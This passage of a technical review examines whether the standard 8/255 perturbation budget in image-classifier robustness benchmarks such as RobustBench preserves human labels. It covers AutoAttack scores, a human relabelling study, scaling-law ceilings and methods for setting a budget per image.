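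If an experimenter tests only a few perturbation sizes and reports the first one at which people name a new class, any error from the spacing will be an overestimate, because the change may have happened anywhere between the previous size and the reported one. The possible error grows with the gap between those two sizes.

More participants would narrow the intervals in Borji's study but wouldn't correct the last mistake in the table. The attack searched for changes that kept a network's label, and the noise was added in a random direction, so neither was designed to make people see a new class.

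## Checking whether a benchmark's budget preserves labels

A robustness benchmark applies the same budget to every picture, so researchers can check it without measuring a threshold for each one. They only need to attack the test pictures at that budget and count the pictures that people still assign to their original class. The most used robustness benchmark is CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 186 robust models in four categories of the RobustBench leaderboard, 98 of them in the category for this benchmark.

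### AutoAttack and the current scores

Every model on the leaderboard faces the four attacks that make up AutoAttack:

- APGD-CE is a version of PGD that sets its own step sizes. It raises the cross-entropy loss, which is high when the network gives the original class a low probability.
- APGD-DLR runs the same search with a loss based on differences between the network's class scores. Multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't change this loss, so a network can't weaken the attack just by being very confident.
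- FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's label, and succeeds if that perturbation is within the budget.
- Square is the gradient-free attack that Addepalli and colleagues also used.

These attacks need no tuning, which matters because researchers who test their own defences with badly tuned attacks overestimate how robust the defences are. Talluri (2026) reports in *AUTO-ART* that Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published defences and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers in all but one case, often by more than ten percentage points.

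In April 2026, the top-ranked network on RobustBench had a robust accuracy of 73.71%. It came from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). The network that led in early 2021, with 66.56%, had dropped to eleventh.

The second-place model, MeanSparse, illustrates why AutoAttack gives only an upper bound. It is Bartoldson and colleagues' network with an added operation that suppresses small variations in its internal features. It scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, and Bunzel cites that figure in calling it the most robust model. But the operation disrupts the gradients that attacks follow. When testers reran APGD with a smooth substitute for the operation in the gradient calculation, the score fell to 73.10%, slightly below that of the unmodified network.

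Several papers report higher scores for models not on that list. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, by Wu, Song and colleagues, reports 74.97% for a self-attention network that also labelled 95.76% of clean pictures correctly. In *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, Wang (2026) replaced the last layer of Bartoldson and colleagues' network with one that compares a picture's features to a typical example of each class. This raised robust accuracy from 74.1% to 76.4% on a quarter of the test set, under attacks designed for the new layer.

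The most recent of these scores, 76.11%, comes from *DIGN* (2026), which adapts existing robust models with a defence based on noise.

Noise can make a network look more robust than it is by making the attacker's gradients unreliable. This may have happened in *DIGN*, whose larger CIFAR-10 network labelled 82.09% of clean pictures correctly and 82.07% under a 20-step L2 attack. Unless the L2 budget was tiny, an attack that changes the result for about two pictures in 10,000 is probably missing errors. Talluri describes a similar problem with defences that use a diffusion model to clean up each picture. Their apparent robustness collapsed once researchers computed the gradients correctly and sampled the randomness often enough.

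The leading scores in late 2026 range from about 74% to 76%, depending on which evaluations one trusts. All of these evaluations use the original label as the correct answer for every attacked image.

### Showing the failures to people

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know why a dataset as simple as CIFAR-10 remained unsolved. Their network has 366 million parameters, and they trained it on 500 million pictures, most of them synthetic. It labelled 93.68% of clean test pictures correctly. They then checked whether its failures under attack were really mistakes:

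1. They ran AutoAttack on all 10,000 test pictures. The network kept the original label for 7,371 and failed on the other 2,629.
2. Three members of the research team labelled the attacked versions of those 2,629 pictures. They chose among the ten classes and rated their confidence as low or high.
3. They labelled the clean versions too, but only after the attacked ones, so a clean picture couldn't prime them.
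4. GPT-4 labelled the attacked pictures, following similar written instructions.
5. The researchers called a picture valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence.

By this rule, 1,902 of the pictures were valid and 727 were invalid. In 39% of the invalid pictures, or about 284, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. Bartoldson and colleagues call these pictures deceptive because they clearly show another class. In one example, a horse had come to look like a dog. They call the rest ambiguous because those don't clearly show anything.

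The rule makes it fairly easy for a picture to count as valid. If two people confidently see a dog and the third confidently sees the original horse, the picture is valid. A picture can also be valid by luck, since if all four raters guessed at random among ten classes, at least two would pick the original about 5% of the time. Adding GPT-4 could only increase the number of valid pictures, because the rule counts correct answers and ignores wrong ones. GPT-4 gave the original label for 44% of the attacked pictures, compared with an average of 64% for the people.

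The raters also had some advantages over ordinary observers, since they knew the pictures had been attacked and saw a running score as they worked. Someone who keeps seeing horses altered to look like dogs may start answering "horse" whenever a dog looks slightly odd, which would reduce the number of invalid pictures. But CIFAR-10 photographs are so small that people mislabel some of them even without an attack, which would increase that number.

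### Rescoring the network

Bartoldson and colleagues removed the invalid pictures from the test and recalculated the score:

7,371 / (10,000 − 727) = 7,371 / 9,273 = 79.49%

Deleting the deceptive pictures arguably penalizes the network unfairly, because its answer matched that of most raters. One could instead accept the new human label for those pictures and delete only the remaining 443 or so.

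| Treatment of invalid pictures | Calculation | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the original labels | 7,371 / 10,000 | 73.71% |
| Remove all 727 | 7,371 / 9,273 | 79.49% |
| Relabel the deceptive ones and remove the rest | 7,655 / 9,557 | 80.1% |

The correction is large compared with the differences between models. First and second place on the leaderboard are 61 pictures apart. The whole improvement since early 2021 is 715 pictures, slightly fewer than the 727 that Bartoldson and colleagues judged invalid. Invalid pictures also matter more as models improve. They make up 28% of this network's failures, but if a future network failed on only 1,000 pictures and 727 of those were invalid, they would make up about 73%.

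The new score is biased because the researchers looked for invalid pictures only among the network's failures. Some of the 7,371 successes may also have stopped showing the original class. If 200 of them had, removing those too would lower the score slightly, to 7,171 / 9,073, or 79.0%.

A more serious problem would arise if other researchers tested their models on the remaining 9,273 pictures. Bartoldson and colleagues' network got every deleted picture wrong. Another model might also get 7,371 pictures right on the full test, including 227 of the deleted ones. It would then score 7,144 / 9,273, or 77.0%, on the reduced test, compared with 79.49% for Bartoldson and colleagues' network. A fair reduced test would need to delete pictures found by attacking many different models.

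### Estimating how people would score

Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated that people would have an average accuracy of 90.46% on the attacked test set. They assumed that people would label all 7,371 of the network's successes correctly and added the raters' average result on its failures:

(7,371 + 1,675) / 10,000 = 90.46%

Most of this figure therefore depends on pictures that the raters never saw. People make mistakes on CIFAR-10, and an attack can damage a picture without fooling the network. If people mislabelled 2% of the 7,371 pictures, their overall accuracy would fall to 89.0%, and if they mislabelled 5%, to 86.8%.

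The errors among the 2,629 failures don't all come from the attack either. On average, the raters got 1,675 right and 954 wrong. Bartoldson and colleagues report that accuracy on the attacked versions was 25% lower than on the clean ones, and at least 21% lower for every rater. If they mean percentage points, average accuracy on the clean versions was about 89%. A typical rater would then have mislabelled about 297 of these pictures without any attack, and the attack added about 657 errors. (If they mean a relative drop of 25%, clean accuracy was about 85% and the attack added about 560.)

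So the attack caused errors on roughly 6% or 7% of the whole test set, and errors on another 3% or 4% were already present. If only the errors caused by the attack counted, people would score about 93% or 94% instead of 90.46%.

Some of the "attacked" pictures may not have changed at all. The network's clean accuracy was 93.68%, so it must have mislabelled 632 pictures before the attack began, and AutoAttack ordinarily skips pictures that are already mislabelled. Unless the researchers changed this, 632 of the 2,629 attacked pictures shown to the raters were unaltered. All of the added errors would then come from the other 1,997, where the raters' accuracy would have dropped by about 33 points instead of 25.

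This also affects the count of invalid pictures, since an unaltered photograph can be hard to recognise or be mislabelled in the dataset. Bartoldson and colleagues could estimate how many of the 727 were invalid from the start by applying the same rule to the raters' answers on the clean versions.

Even a corrected figure wouldn't measure how robust people are, because the attack searched for perturbations that fool this network. Bartoldson and colleagues point out that the result doesn't represent how well people would do against perturbations designed to fool them.

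### What the count says about label-change distances

If people name the original class in a clean photograph and clearly see another class after a perturbation of at most 8/255, that photograph has an ε∗ of at most 8/255. This applies to the deceptive pictures, which are about 2.8% of the test set. It doesn't apply to the ambiguous ones, because ε∗ requires people to name a new class. But ambiguous pictures still violate the benchmark's assumption, because people no longer give them the original label.

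The 2.8% figure is uncertain in both directions. It includes any photographs that people would have put in the same wrong class without an attack. "Most of the people" can also mean two out of three, which falls short of the 70% agreement that Tramèr and colleagues required for digits. Pure guessing can't explain many of the cases. If three people guessed at random among ten classes, two or more would match the network's answer only about 3% of the time, or for about 20 of the 727 pictures. But a hint of texture or colour could lead several people to the same guess, and the raters had no "none of these" button.

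There are also several reasons why the count could be too low:

- The raters didn't see the 7,371 pictures on which the network succeeded.
- A picture could count as valid even if most of the people saw a new class.
- AutoAttack stops working on a picture once the network makes a mistake, although a different perturbation within the budget might have changed people's answers.
- The perturbations followed the gradients of one network, whose idea of a class only partly matches people's.

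Reznik and colleagues found that robust models and people often disagree, which makes the last of these important. The ImageNet models they tested kept between 42.2% and 62.3% of labels under AutoAttack at 4/255, so even models that scored well on this kind of test didn't have class boundaries close to people's. An attack guided by human answers might find many more fragile photographs, as editing by hand did with digits.

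The result seems to conflict with Addepalli and colleagues, who judged perturbations at 8/255 imperceptible even when made to attack a robust model. This is probably because they worked with weaker networks. Their best network on RobustBench has a robust accuracy of 58.04%. Bartoldson and colleagues found that attacks on their much stronger network combined several kinds of change, such as changes to edges, textures and colours at important places in the picture. If this is generally true, the same budget becomes less safe as models improve, because attacks on better models use it more effectively.

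A less thorough attack can have a similar effect. Bartoldson and colleagues altered the photograph of the horse with the ten-step attack they used in training, and the result looked partly like a horse and partly like a dog. This single example doesn't show how often training pictures lose their label.

### The predicted ceiling near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues had a second reason to think that nobody could reach 100% on this benchmark. They trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million parameters on between 5 million and 100 million synthetic pictures, and fitted a formula to the results. Such a formula is called a scaling law. For perfect synthetic pictures, it is

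L = 6.69 / N^0.24 + 9.89 / D^0.23 + 0.48

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training pictures and L is the loss on the test set. This loss combines performance on clean and attacked pictures. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, which leaves 0.48. The researchers converted loss to accuracy with a straight line fitted to their trained networks:

accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × L

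A loss of 0.48 corresponds to 89.8% accuracy. This is almost the same as the 90.46% accuracy for people, so the paper suggests that invalid images explain the limit.

The formula works well for networks like those they trained. With adjustments for the quality of the actual synthetic pictures, it predicts an accuracy of about 74% for their best network, close to the measured 73.71%. But the ceiling is far outside that range, because reaching it would require infinitely many parameters, infinitely many training pictures and an image generator whose output was statistically identical to real photographs. With their best generator, the same formula levels off at about 84%.

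The straight line can't hold everywhere either, because it gives an accuracy of 126% at a loss of zero. It must bend before the loss reaches zero, possibly before it reaches 0.48. A second formula, which fitted their data on poor synthetic pictures better, has a constant of 0.52 instead of 0.48, which lowers the ceiling on the same line to 86.8%. The line also predicts accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack, which is usually about one point higher than accuracy under AutoAttack.

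Even if the ceiling were exactly right, it could have a different cause. The constant in a scaling law includes everything that more parameters and more data don't fix. All the networks had the same basic architecture and a similar training method, so either might cause the limit. For example, the researchers trained with label smoothing, which rewards a network for giving the original class a probability of 91% instead of 100%. This alone keeps part of the loss above zero, even when every answer is right.

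The human estimate includes 3 or 4 percentage points of ordinary mistakes on clean pictures. A network need not make these mistakes, since the best standard model labels 99.5% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, according to Bunzel. Excluding them raises the human figure to 93% or 94%, which no longer closely matches the ceiling.

A network can also score higher than people, because it can keep the original label after people have stopped seeing that class, as the certified MNIST network did. A very large network could therefore score above 90.46% on CIFAR-10, although people would consider some of its "correct" answers wrong.

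Repeating the scaling study at a smaller budget, such as 2/255, would test whether invalid pictures cause the ceiling. If they do, the ceiling should rise as they become rarer. But it might also rise if the architecture or training method caused it, since smaller attacks are easier to resist. Researchers would therefore need human labels at each budget to see whether the ceiling changes with the share of invalid pictures.

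Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated how much computation it would take to match people by scaling alone. With unlimited CIFAR-10 data, it would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 top-end processors. Because the scaling curve is nearly flat by then, changing the target human score by one or two points could change this estimate enormously.

### Whether 8/255 is imperceptible

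Researchers often describe the perturbations in this benchmark as imperceptible. Wu and colleagues do so when they introduce adversarial attacks, and Bartoldson and colleagues do so in the first sentence of the paper that reports the 727 invalid pictures.

If "imperceptible" means that people can't tell an attacked picture from the original, the deceptive pictures show that perturbations at 8/255 aren't always imperceptible, even if most are hard to see. People can tell the difference when a photograph shows a cat before the attack and a bird after it.

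Evidence from larger photographs also counts against it. Before asking people to spot perturbed photographs of birds, Redgrave and Czajka gave them an unaltered picture and a "highly perturbed" one, with a budget of 8/255, to show them what to look for. Those photographs were 224 pixels square, so the result doesn't give a detection threshold for CIFAR-10, but it does show that 8/255 is not always too small to see.

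For the network they attacked, Bartoldson and colleagues' data support the weaker claim that people usually still recognise the original class at 8/255. If we accept their count and assume that the 7,371 successes are valid, 92.7% of attacked pictures still show the original class. But the benchmark assumes that every picture keeps its class under any perturbation within the budget, not just those that AutoAttack found.

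### Repeating the check

The three raters in this study all belonged to the team that built the network. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge that three raters are few, and they put some of the pictures in an online quiz so that others could add their answers. In April 2026, RobustBench still listed their network at 73.71%, the score based on the original labels.

Human checks of other attacks can give quite different results. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tested an attack that covers photographs with geometric masks. Six people sorted the masked pictures into ten ImageNet classes without a time limit and were right more than 93% of the time at every level of difficulty. The masks reduced the accuracy of most of the models much more sharply. The study used only 25 pictures per level, but it suggests that an obvious perturbation can fool a network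 and still preserve the label. The masks don't follow a robust model's gradient, so they aren't especially likely to add features of another class.

An outside check of the CIFAR-10 result would be inexpensive. Reznik and colleagues recruited people online at $12 an hour, and each judged 168 pictures in about 20 minutes. At that rate, getting ten answers for each of the 2,629 attacked pictures would take 157 people and cost about $630 in pay. Covering all 10,000, including those the network classified correctly, would take about 600 people and $2,400. The actual cost would be higher, because choosing among ten classes and "none of these" takes longer than choosing between two, and other people would have to label the clean versions. With ten answers per picture, researchers could apply a 70% rule and distinguish pictures that people assign to a new class from pictures they no longer recognize.

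## Setting a budget when the threshold differs from image to image

A budget can suit one image and be too large for another. Suppose three photographs have label-change distances (ε\*) of 6/255, 12/255 and 40/255, and a tester uses the common budget of 8/255.

- The first shows a grey bird against a cloud, and a perturbation of 6/255 makes people see a deer. A classifier has to keep answering "bird" to count as robust, so a perfect score requires a mistake.
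- The second changes class only at 12/255. No perturbation within the budget shows people a new class, so the test is fair, though it leaves the range from 8/255 to 12/255 unexamined.
- The third changes class at 40/255. A classifier can pass the test and still fail at 10/255, a quarter of the way to any new class.

A budget of 16/255 would require mistakes on the first two pictures. A budget of 5/255 would require none, but it would cover only an eighth of the third picture's distance. The largest safe budget for a whole test set is just below its smallest ε\*, so one picture with a very small ε\* can limit the budget for a set of 10,000.

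### The case that a shared budget is safe

This matters little if even the most fragile picture has an ε\* well above the usual budgets. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues provide some evidence for that in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020). They measured how close pictures of different classes come to each other in four datasets, including SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. All distances are L∞.

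| Dataset | Closest training pictures of different classes | Closest test and training pictures of different classes | Usual budget, according to the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

The researchers excluded a few duplicates with conflicting labels and very noisy pictures from the last two datasets. In CIFAR-10, the closest training pictures of different classes are 0.212 apart, or 54/255. If an attacker changes each by up to 8/255, they are still at least 38/255 apart.

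Yang and colleagues call data r-separated if pictures of different classes are always at least 2r apart. They prove that some classifier then labels every picture correctly and gives the same answer under any perturbation smaller than r. The classifier measures how far a picture is from the nearest member of each class and picks the closest class. For example, a CIFAR-10 cat is at least 54/255 from every picture of another class. After a change of 8/255, it is at most 8/255 from the class "cat" and still at least 46/255 from every other class, so the answer is still "cat". They conclude that the data allow a classifier to be both accurate and robust, and that robust networks lose accuracy because of how researchers train them.

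Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019), in *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, had claimed the opposite, that at 8/255 the regions around CIFAR-10 pictures of different classes overlap, so no classifier can keep each picture's label throughout its region. Their example is a picture of a bird with pictures of deer less than 8/255 away, but those deer pictures are not in the training set. Yang and colleagues considered only pictures in the datasets, while Balaji and colleagues also considered pictures that someone could make.

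ε\* depends on pictures that someone could make. As Tramèr and colleagues point out, people agree on labels for many pictures that would never turn up in a dataset. MNIST shows how much this matters. Its test digits are at least 0.812 from any training digit of another class, yet hand edits of only 0.3 gave 26% of digits a new class. The classifier in Yang and colleagues' proof would get all of those edited digits wrong. Each is within 0.3 of its original and more than 0.5 from every training digit of another class, so the classifier would keep the old label.

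Dataset separation gives only an upper bound on ε\*. If the nearest picture of another class is 54/255 away, replacing one picture with the other changes the class, so ε\* is at most 54/255, but it could be much smaller, for example 6/255.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only the datasets, not everything the datasets represent. They suggest that some dogs may look like cats, but clean datasets mostly leave such pictures out. Leaving them out increases the separation between classes without making any remaining picture harder to alter.

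*Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) raises a different objection. A picture can be far from every other class but even farther from the other members of its own class, so a program that labels pictures by comparing them with the nearest training pictures would mislabel it. The classifier in the proof avoids this problem only because it has access to every member of every class in advance.

### Why a better distance is hard to build

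A single budget for all pictures would be easier to defend if the distance measure matched what people see, so that every picture was closer to all pictures of its own class than to any picture of another. Tramèr and colleagues call such a distance aligned with human labels. Building one is as hard as building a perfect classifier, because a program could use it to label any picture correctly by comparing the picture with one stored example per class and choosing the nearest.

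The argument also works in reverse. Someone with a perfect classifier can define the distance between two pictures as 0 if the classifier gives them the same label and 1 otherwise. That distance is aligned, but using it in a robustness test would be circular, because the tester would already need the correct label for every perturbed picture.

The result rules out an easy way to get perfect alignment, but an imperfect distance may still be much better than L∞. Even an aligned distance might not allow one budget for every image, because the definition only compares distances from the same starting image. One photograph could be at a distance of 6 from the nearest image of another class, while a second photograph could be at a distance of 60.

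### A limit that applies to every classifier

Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, prove that any classifier, including a person, will change its class label under some small perturbations. They call a class "interesting" if it contains at least one image and no more than half of all possible images of n × n pixels with h colour values per pixel. At most one class can be too large to qualify.

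Their theorem limits how many members of an interesting class can be robust. For any c above 0, the share that stay in the class under every change to 2 + c√h · n values is less than

2e^(−2c²)

With c = 1.63, this share is about 1%. A CIFAR-10 image has n = 32 and h = 3, so changing at most 92 well-chosen values out of 3,072 is enough to move about 99% of the images in any interesting class out of it. A second theorem gives an L2 distance of about 3.7 for the same share. Neither theorem restricts L∞ budgets such as 8/255, because the bounds approach 1, the full range of a pixel value, as p grows.

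The proof treats each image as a point and links two points if the images differ in one value. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a class that contains at most half the points has nearly all its members close to its edge. If many members were far from the edge, the points surrounding them would all belong to the class too, but there would be more of these points than the class contains.

These numbers don't apply to photographs. The theorem counts every combination of pixel values equally, and nearly all combinations look like static. Every photograph ever taken could be among the robust 1%, and the theorem would still hold. Of all the pixel combinations that people would call dogs, most are probably faint dogs in heavy noise, because most members of a class lie near its edge.

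The theorem also doesn't specify what label, if any, an image gets when it leaves its class. Dai and Gifford imagine a person who labels images on a screen and may leave any of them unlabelled. If at least half of all images get no label, small changes can turn most labelled images into unlabelled ones. This is recognition loss, which doesn't count towards ε\*.

No general theorem can give a much lower limit on the number of changed values. Dai and Gifford describe a classifier that only checks whether the sum of all pixel values is below half its maximum. It can't distinguish a dog from a cat, but up to a constant factor, it is as robust as any classifier can be over all possible images.

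### Separate training for perturbations that change the class

Since no theorem gives a safe budget for photographs, some researchers have tried to make training depend less on having such a budget. Addepalli and colleagues first measured the drawbacks of raising the budget. They trained CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255 and at 16/255 with ordinary PGD training and three variants. TRADES trains a network to give similar probabilities for a clean picture and its perturbed version. AWP also perturbs the network's parameters during training. Friendly adversarial training stops an attack once it has fooled the network.

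| Method | Clean accuracy, trained at 8/255 and 16/255 | AutoAttack at 8/255 | Gradient attack at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 81.12%, 64.93% | 48.58%, 46.21% | 15.77%, 26.73% |
| TRADES | 80.53%, 75.30% | 49.42%, 35.12% | 19.27%, 10.10% |
| AWP | 80.47%, 71.63% | 49.87%, 40.55% | 19.66%, 15.92% |
| Friendly adversarial training | 84.36%, 75.27% | 48.14%, 47.34% | 15.18%, 22.93% |

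In each cell, the first figure is for the network trained at 8/255 and the second for the one trained at 16/255. With TRADES and AWP, the larger training budget made the network less robust even to perturbations of 16/255.

Addepalli and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to conflicting labels. For example, training may force a network to answer "frog" for a picture that has come to look partly like a deer. This explanation is plausible, but the loss doesn't prove it. Networks trained with *SORA* (2026), a method that speeds up adversarial training, had a clean accuracy of 87.85% when trained at 4/255, 79.90% at 8/255, 72.18% at 12/255 and 67.66% at 16/255. The largest drop is between 4/255 and 8/255, where changes of class should be rarest. Something else must therefore cause much of the loss, perhaps the difficulty of learning to resist any attack at all.

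Addepalli and colleagues' own method, Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training, uses different targets for perturbations that keep the class and those that change it. When the final budget is 16/255, it works as follows:

1. Begin with attacks at 4/255 and gradually raise the budget. Up to 12/255, assume that every perturbation keeps its label, and train the network to give the perturbed picture the same probabilities as the clean one.
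2. Above 12/255, alternate between two kinds of attack. The first raises the network's loss but pays a penalty for increasing LPIPS, the network-based distance, so that the picture still looks like the original. The network again learns to match its answer for the clean picture.
3. The second attack has no such penalty. It finds a perturbation Δ₂ at a budget at least as large as the final one, then cuts it back to the current budget to get Δ₁. The network learns to give the smaller perturbation an answer between those for the clean picture and the larger perturbation.

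The loss for the third step is

KL( f(x + Δ₁) ‖ α · f(x) + (1 − α) · f(x + Δ₂) )

where f gives the network's probabilities for each class, and α is between 0 and 1. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. Every step also includes the ordinary loss on the clean picture.

Suppose a network assigns "frog" a probability of 90% on a clean image of a frog and 30% on the strongly perturbed version. With α = 0.8, the target for the smaller perturbation is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%. This target lets the network assign a slightly lower probability to "frog" as a deer begins to appear, which ordinary adversarial training would penalise.

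The method's clean accuracy was 80.24%, close to the 80.47% of AWP trained at 8/255. It raised accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 from 49.87% to 50.88%. Against gradient-free attacks at 16/255, which the researchers believe preserve the class, accuracy rose from 27.20% to 29.56%.

Removing both special features, the LPIPS penalty and the mixed target, lowered clean accuracy to 77.16% but raised accuracy under a gradient attack at 16/255 from 22.73% to 24.93%. The full method was therefore slightly worse by the usual measure of robustness. Whether that is an improvement or a loss depends on whether its extra "errors" occur on pictures that really have changed class.

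Only human labels could settle whether a perturbation changes an image's class, and Addepalli and colleagues considered them too expensive to collect during training. Their method instead uses the type of attack to decide whether a perturbation counts as class-changing, and it uses the network's prediction in place of a human label. Relying on the prediction is risky, because robust networks can label perturbed images differently from people, as Tramèr and colleagues found with altered digits.

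LPIPS separated the two kinds of perturbation well when computed with a robust network, but failed to when computed with a standard AlexNet. Yet Laidlaw and colleagues found that the AlexNet version best predicted whether people notice a change. A distance that predicts whether people notice a change to an image may therefore be a poor guide to whether its class has changed.

#### Contrast as a clue to the threshold

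Addepalli and colleagues suggest that an image's contrast largely determines how big a perturbation must be to change its class. They attacked CIFAR-10 and SVHN images at a large budget, then reduced the perturbations to fit smaller budgets. In the examples they show, the low-contrast images had changed class at the two largest budgets, while the high-contrast images had not.

Arithmetic supports the idea for L∞. A budget of 8/255 lets an attacker raise one pixel by 8 levels and lower its neighbour by 8, which changes the difference between them by 16. A grey bird 12 levels darker than the cloud behind it can therefore vanish or even become lighter than the cloud, while a black bird 150 levels darker will still be at least 134 levels darker.

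The researchers judged the changes of class by eye, so the link between contrast and class changes is still a hypothesis. Testing it would be fairly easy, since a program can compute contrast for a whole dataset and people would need to label attacked versions of only a few hundred pictures. The researchers put the limit for imperceptible changes at 4/255 on SVHN and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, so a budget that suits one dataset may be too large for another.

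### A separate training budget for each image

Balaji and colleagues give each training picture its own budget, which changes as the network learns. After a few rounds of ordinary adversarial training, the program attacks each picture at slightly more than its current budget. If the network still gives the original label, the budget goes up. If the network fails, the program tries again at the current budget and lowers that budget if the network fails again. The program averages each new budget with the old one to keep the changes gradual.

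On CIFAR-10, this raised a ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 83.20% to 87.26%, while its accuracy under a 1,000-step PGD attack at 8/255 fell only from 42.36% to 41.16%. A larger network improved on both measures. On ImageNet, compared with training at a fixed 16/255, it raised a ResNet-50's clean accuracy from 50.99% to 62.71% but lowered its accuracy under attack at 16/255 from 35.82% to 22.72%.

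Balaji and colleagues looked at the budgets the program had set. Many pictures with small budgets seemed ambiguous, and perturbations of 16/255 visibly changed their class. Pictures with large budgets were clear and kept their class. This evidence is encouraging, but it comes from the researchers' own inspection of examples.

The program never uses human answers, so it can set a budget too low or too high. If the network fails at 5/255 on the invented picture with an ε\* of 40/255, the program will lower that picture's budget, although the network needs more training on it. If the network keeps its answer at 10/255 on the picture with an ε\* of 6/255, the program will raise the budget further and train the network to ignore a change of class.

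Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, object that fixed budgets are arbitrary and rest on unreliable assumptions about what people can see. They use a picture's margin instead, which is the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the network wrong:

d(x) = min { ‖Δ‖ : f(x + Δ) ≠ y }

Here f(x) is the network's label. The definition of the margin is close to that of ε\*, but it uses the network's label instead of people's. To estimate the margin, the program runs PGD once and then searches along the resulting direction for the point where the network's label changes. Training on the picture at that point pushes the network's boundary farther away. This continues until the margin reaches d_max, a cap that is the same for every picture.

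The shared cap brings back the original problem, because with d_max at 20/255, training would try to push the margins of the first two invented pictures past their label-change distances of 6/255 and 12/255. Ding and colleagues report that their MMA-trained networks matched the best conventionally trained ones without careful tuning of the budget. However, *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024) says that MMA training was no more robust than standard adversarial training under AutoAttack. That paper proposes preset formulas that give larger budgets to pictures on which the network is already robust.

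A newer method sets the budget using the network's confidence in the correct label. In *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sorted each batch of 128 CIFAR-10 pictures into 32 groups by this confidence. Lowering the budget from 8/255 to 4/255 for only the lowest-confidence group raised clean accuracy by 1.06 percentage points and accuracy under PGD attack by 0.47. Raising the budget for such pictures sometimes made robustness collapse.

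In each batch, their full method sets a budget near 4/255 for about eight pictures and near 12/255 for about eight others, and leaves the rest at 8/255. It also changes the training targets for pictures that the network misclassifies. The trained network correctly classified 59.33% of pictures under a 50-step PGD attack at 8/255, compared with 55.41% for an earlier fast method.

Smaller budgets on low-confidence pictures may help because those pictures change class easily, or because the network can't learn from strong attacks on pictures it already gets wrong. Zhao and colleagues prefer the second explanation. Comparing the assigned budgets with human labels for the same attacked pictures would help to tell the two explanations apart.

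### Replacing the distance

Another approach keeps one budget but measures perturbations differently. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, measure how far a perturbation moves a picture towards a change of class. They call a direction u unsafe if moving far enough along it changes the correct label. Let g(x, u) be how far picture x can move in that direction before its label changes. The threat from a perturbation Δ is then the largest value, over all unsafe directions, of

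max(⟨Δ, u⟩, 0) / g(x, u)

where ⟨Δ, u⟩ is how far Δ moves the picture along u. Suppose the label changes after a distance of 10 in some direction. A perturbation of length 8 straight along it has a threat of at least 0.8. Random noise of the same length might move the picture only 0.1 in that direction, which contributes just 0.01.

If the tester knew every unsafe direction, one budget would be safe for every picture. Any perturbation that changes the class points in an unsafe direction and extends at least as far as the point where the class changes, so its threat is at least 1. A budget just below 1 would therefore exclude all such perturbations. But finding every unsafe direction requires knowing how people would label every possible picture, which is the difficulty that Tramèr and colleagues' proof predicts.

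In practice, Muthukumar and colleagues compute their new measure of threat using the directions from a picture towards training pictures of other classes. In one example, noise, blur and a change in colour saturation each leave a rose hip recognisable at an L∞ size of 240/255, while a fourth perturbation of the same size changes its class. The measure gives the fourth a higher threat than the other three. They report that it separates safe from unsafe perturbations about as well as DreamSim, a network-based distance tuned on human judgments of similarity.

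Training pictures may be a poor guide to the smallest perturbations that change people's answers, though. In Gaziv and colleagues' experiment, blending in a photograph of the target animal had no effect on people's answers, while equally large perturbations from a robust network often made people choose the target. Such perturbations may not point towards any particular training picture, and if so, the practical measure could give them fairly low threat scores. Showing people pictures with equal threat scores but different kinds of perturbation would test this.

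Laidlaw and colleagues instead trained networks against any perturbation within a fixed LPIPS distance, aiming to resist many kinds of attack, including ones that shift parts of a picture or change its colours. They tested five kinds on 100 ImageNet classes and counted a picture as correct only if the network resisted all five. Their best network scored 32.5%, compared with 12.3% for L2 training and 0.5% for L∞ training. Its accuracy on unperturbed pictures was 72.6%, compared with 75.3% for L2 training and 81.7% for L∞ training.

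This is the only method here with a substantial human study behind it. The study let the researchers choose budgets at which different attacks were about equally visible. But participants only said whether two pictures were the same or different, so we can't tell from their answers whether the class changed in the pairs they called different, or how the label-change distance varies from picture to picture.

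### Choosing and reporting a budget

Tramèr and colleagues called for a more principled way to choose budgets. Until a distance reliably follows human labels, a tester can measure how often a proposed budget fails:

1. Decide on the dataset, the distance and the rule for a human label, such as 70% agreement among at least ten people. Also decide what share of label changes is acceptable, before seeing any results.
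2. Choose test pictures at random and have people label the clean versions. Report separately any pictures that they already put in another class or can't recognise.
3. Perturb the rest at several budgets, including some above the one proposed. Use attacks that are likely to change what people see, such as targeted attacks on several robust models, and edit some pictures by hand. Run each attack afresh at each budget.
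4. Show the results to people who haven't seen the originals, and include a "none of these" button. If many versions of a picture compete, confirm the successful ones with new raters.
5. At each budget, count the pictures for which at least one perturbation produced a new class. Count separately those that only became unrecognisable. Once a perturbation has changed a picture's class, count that picture at every larger budget too.
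6. Choose the largest budget at which the share of new classes, including its margin of error, is acceptable.

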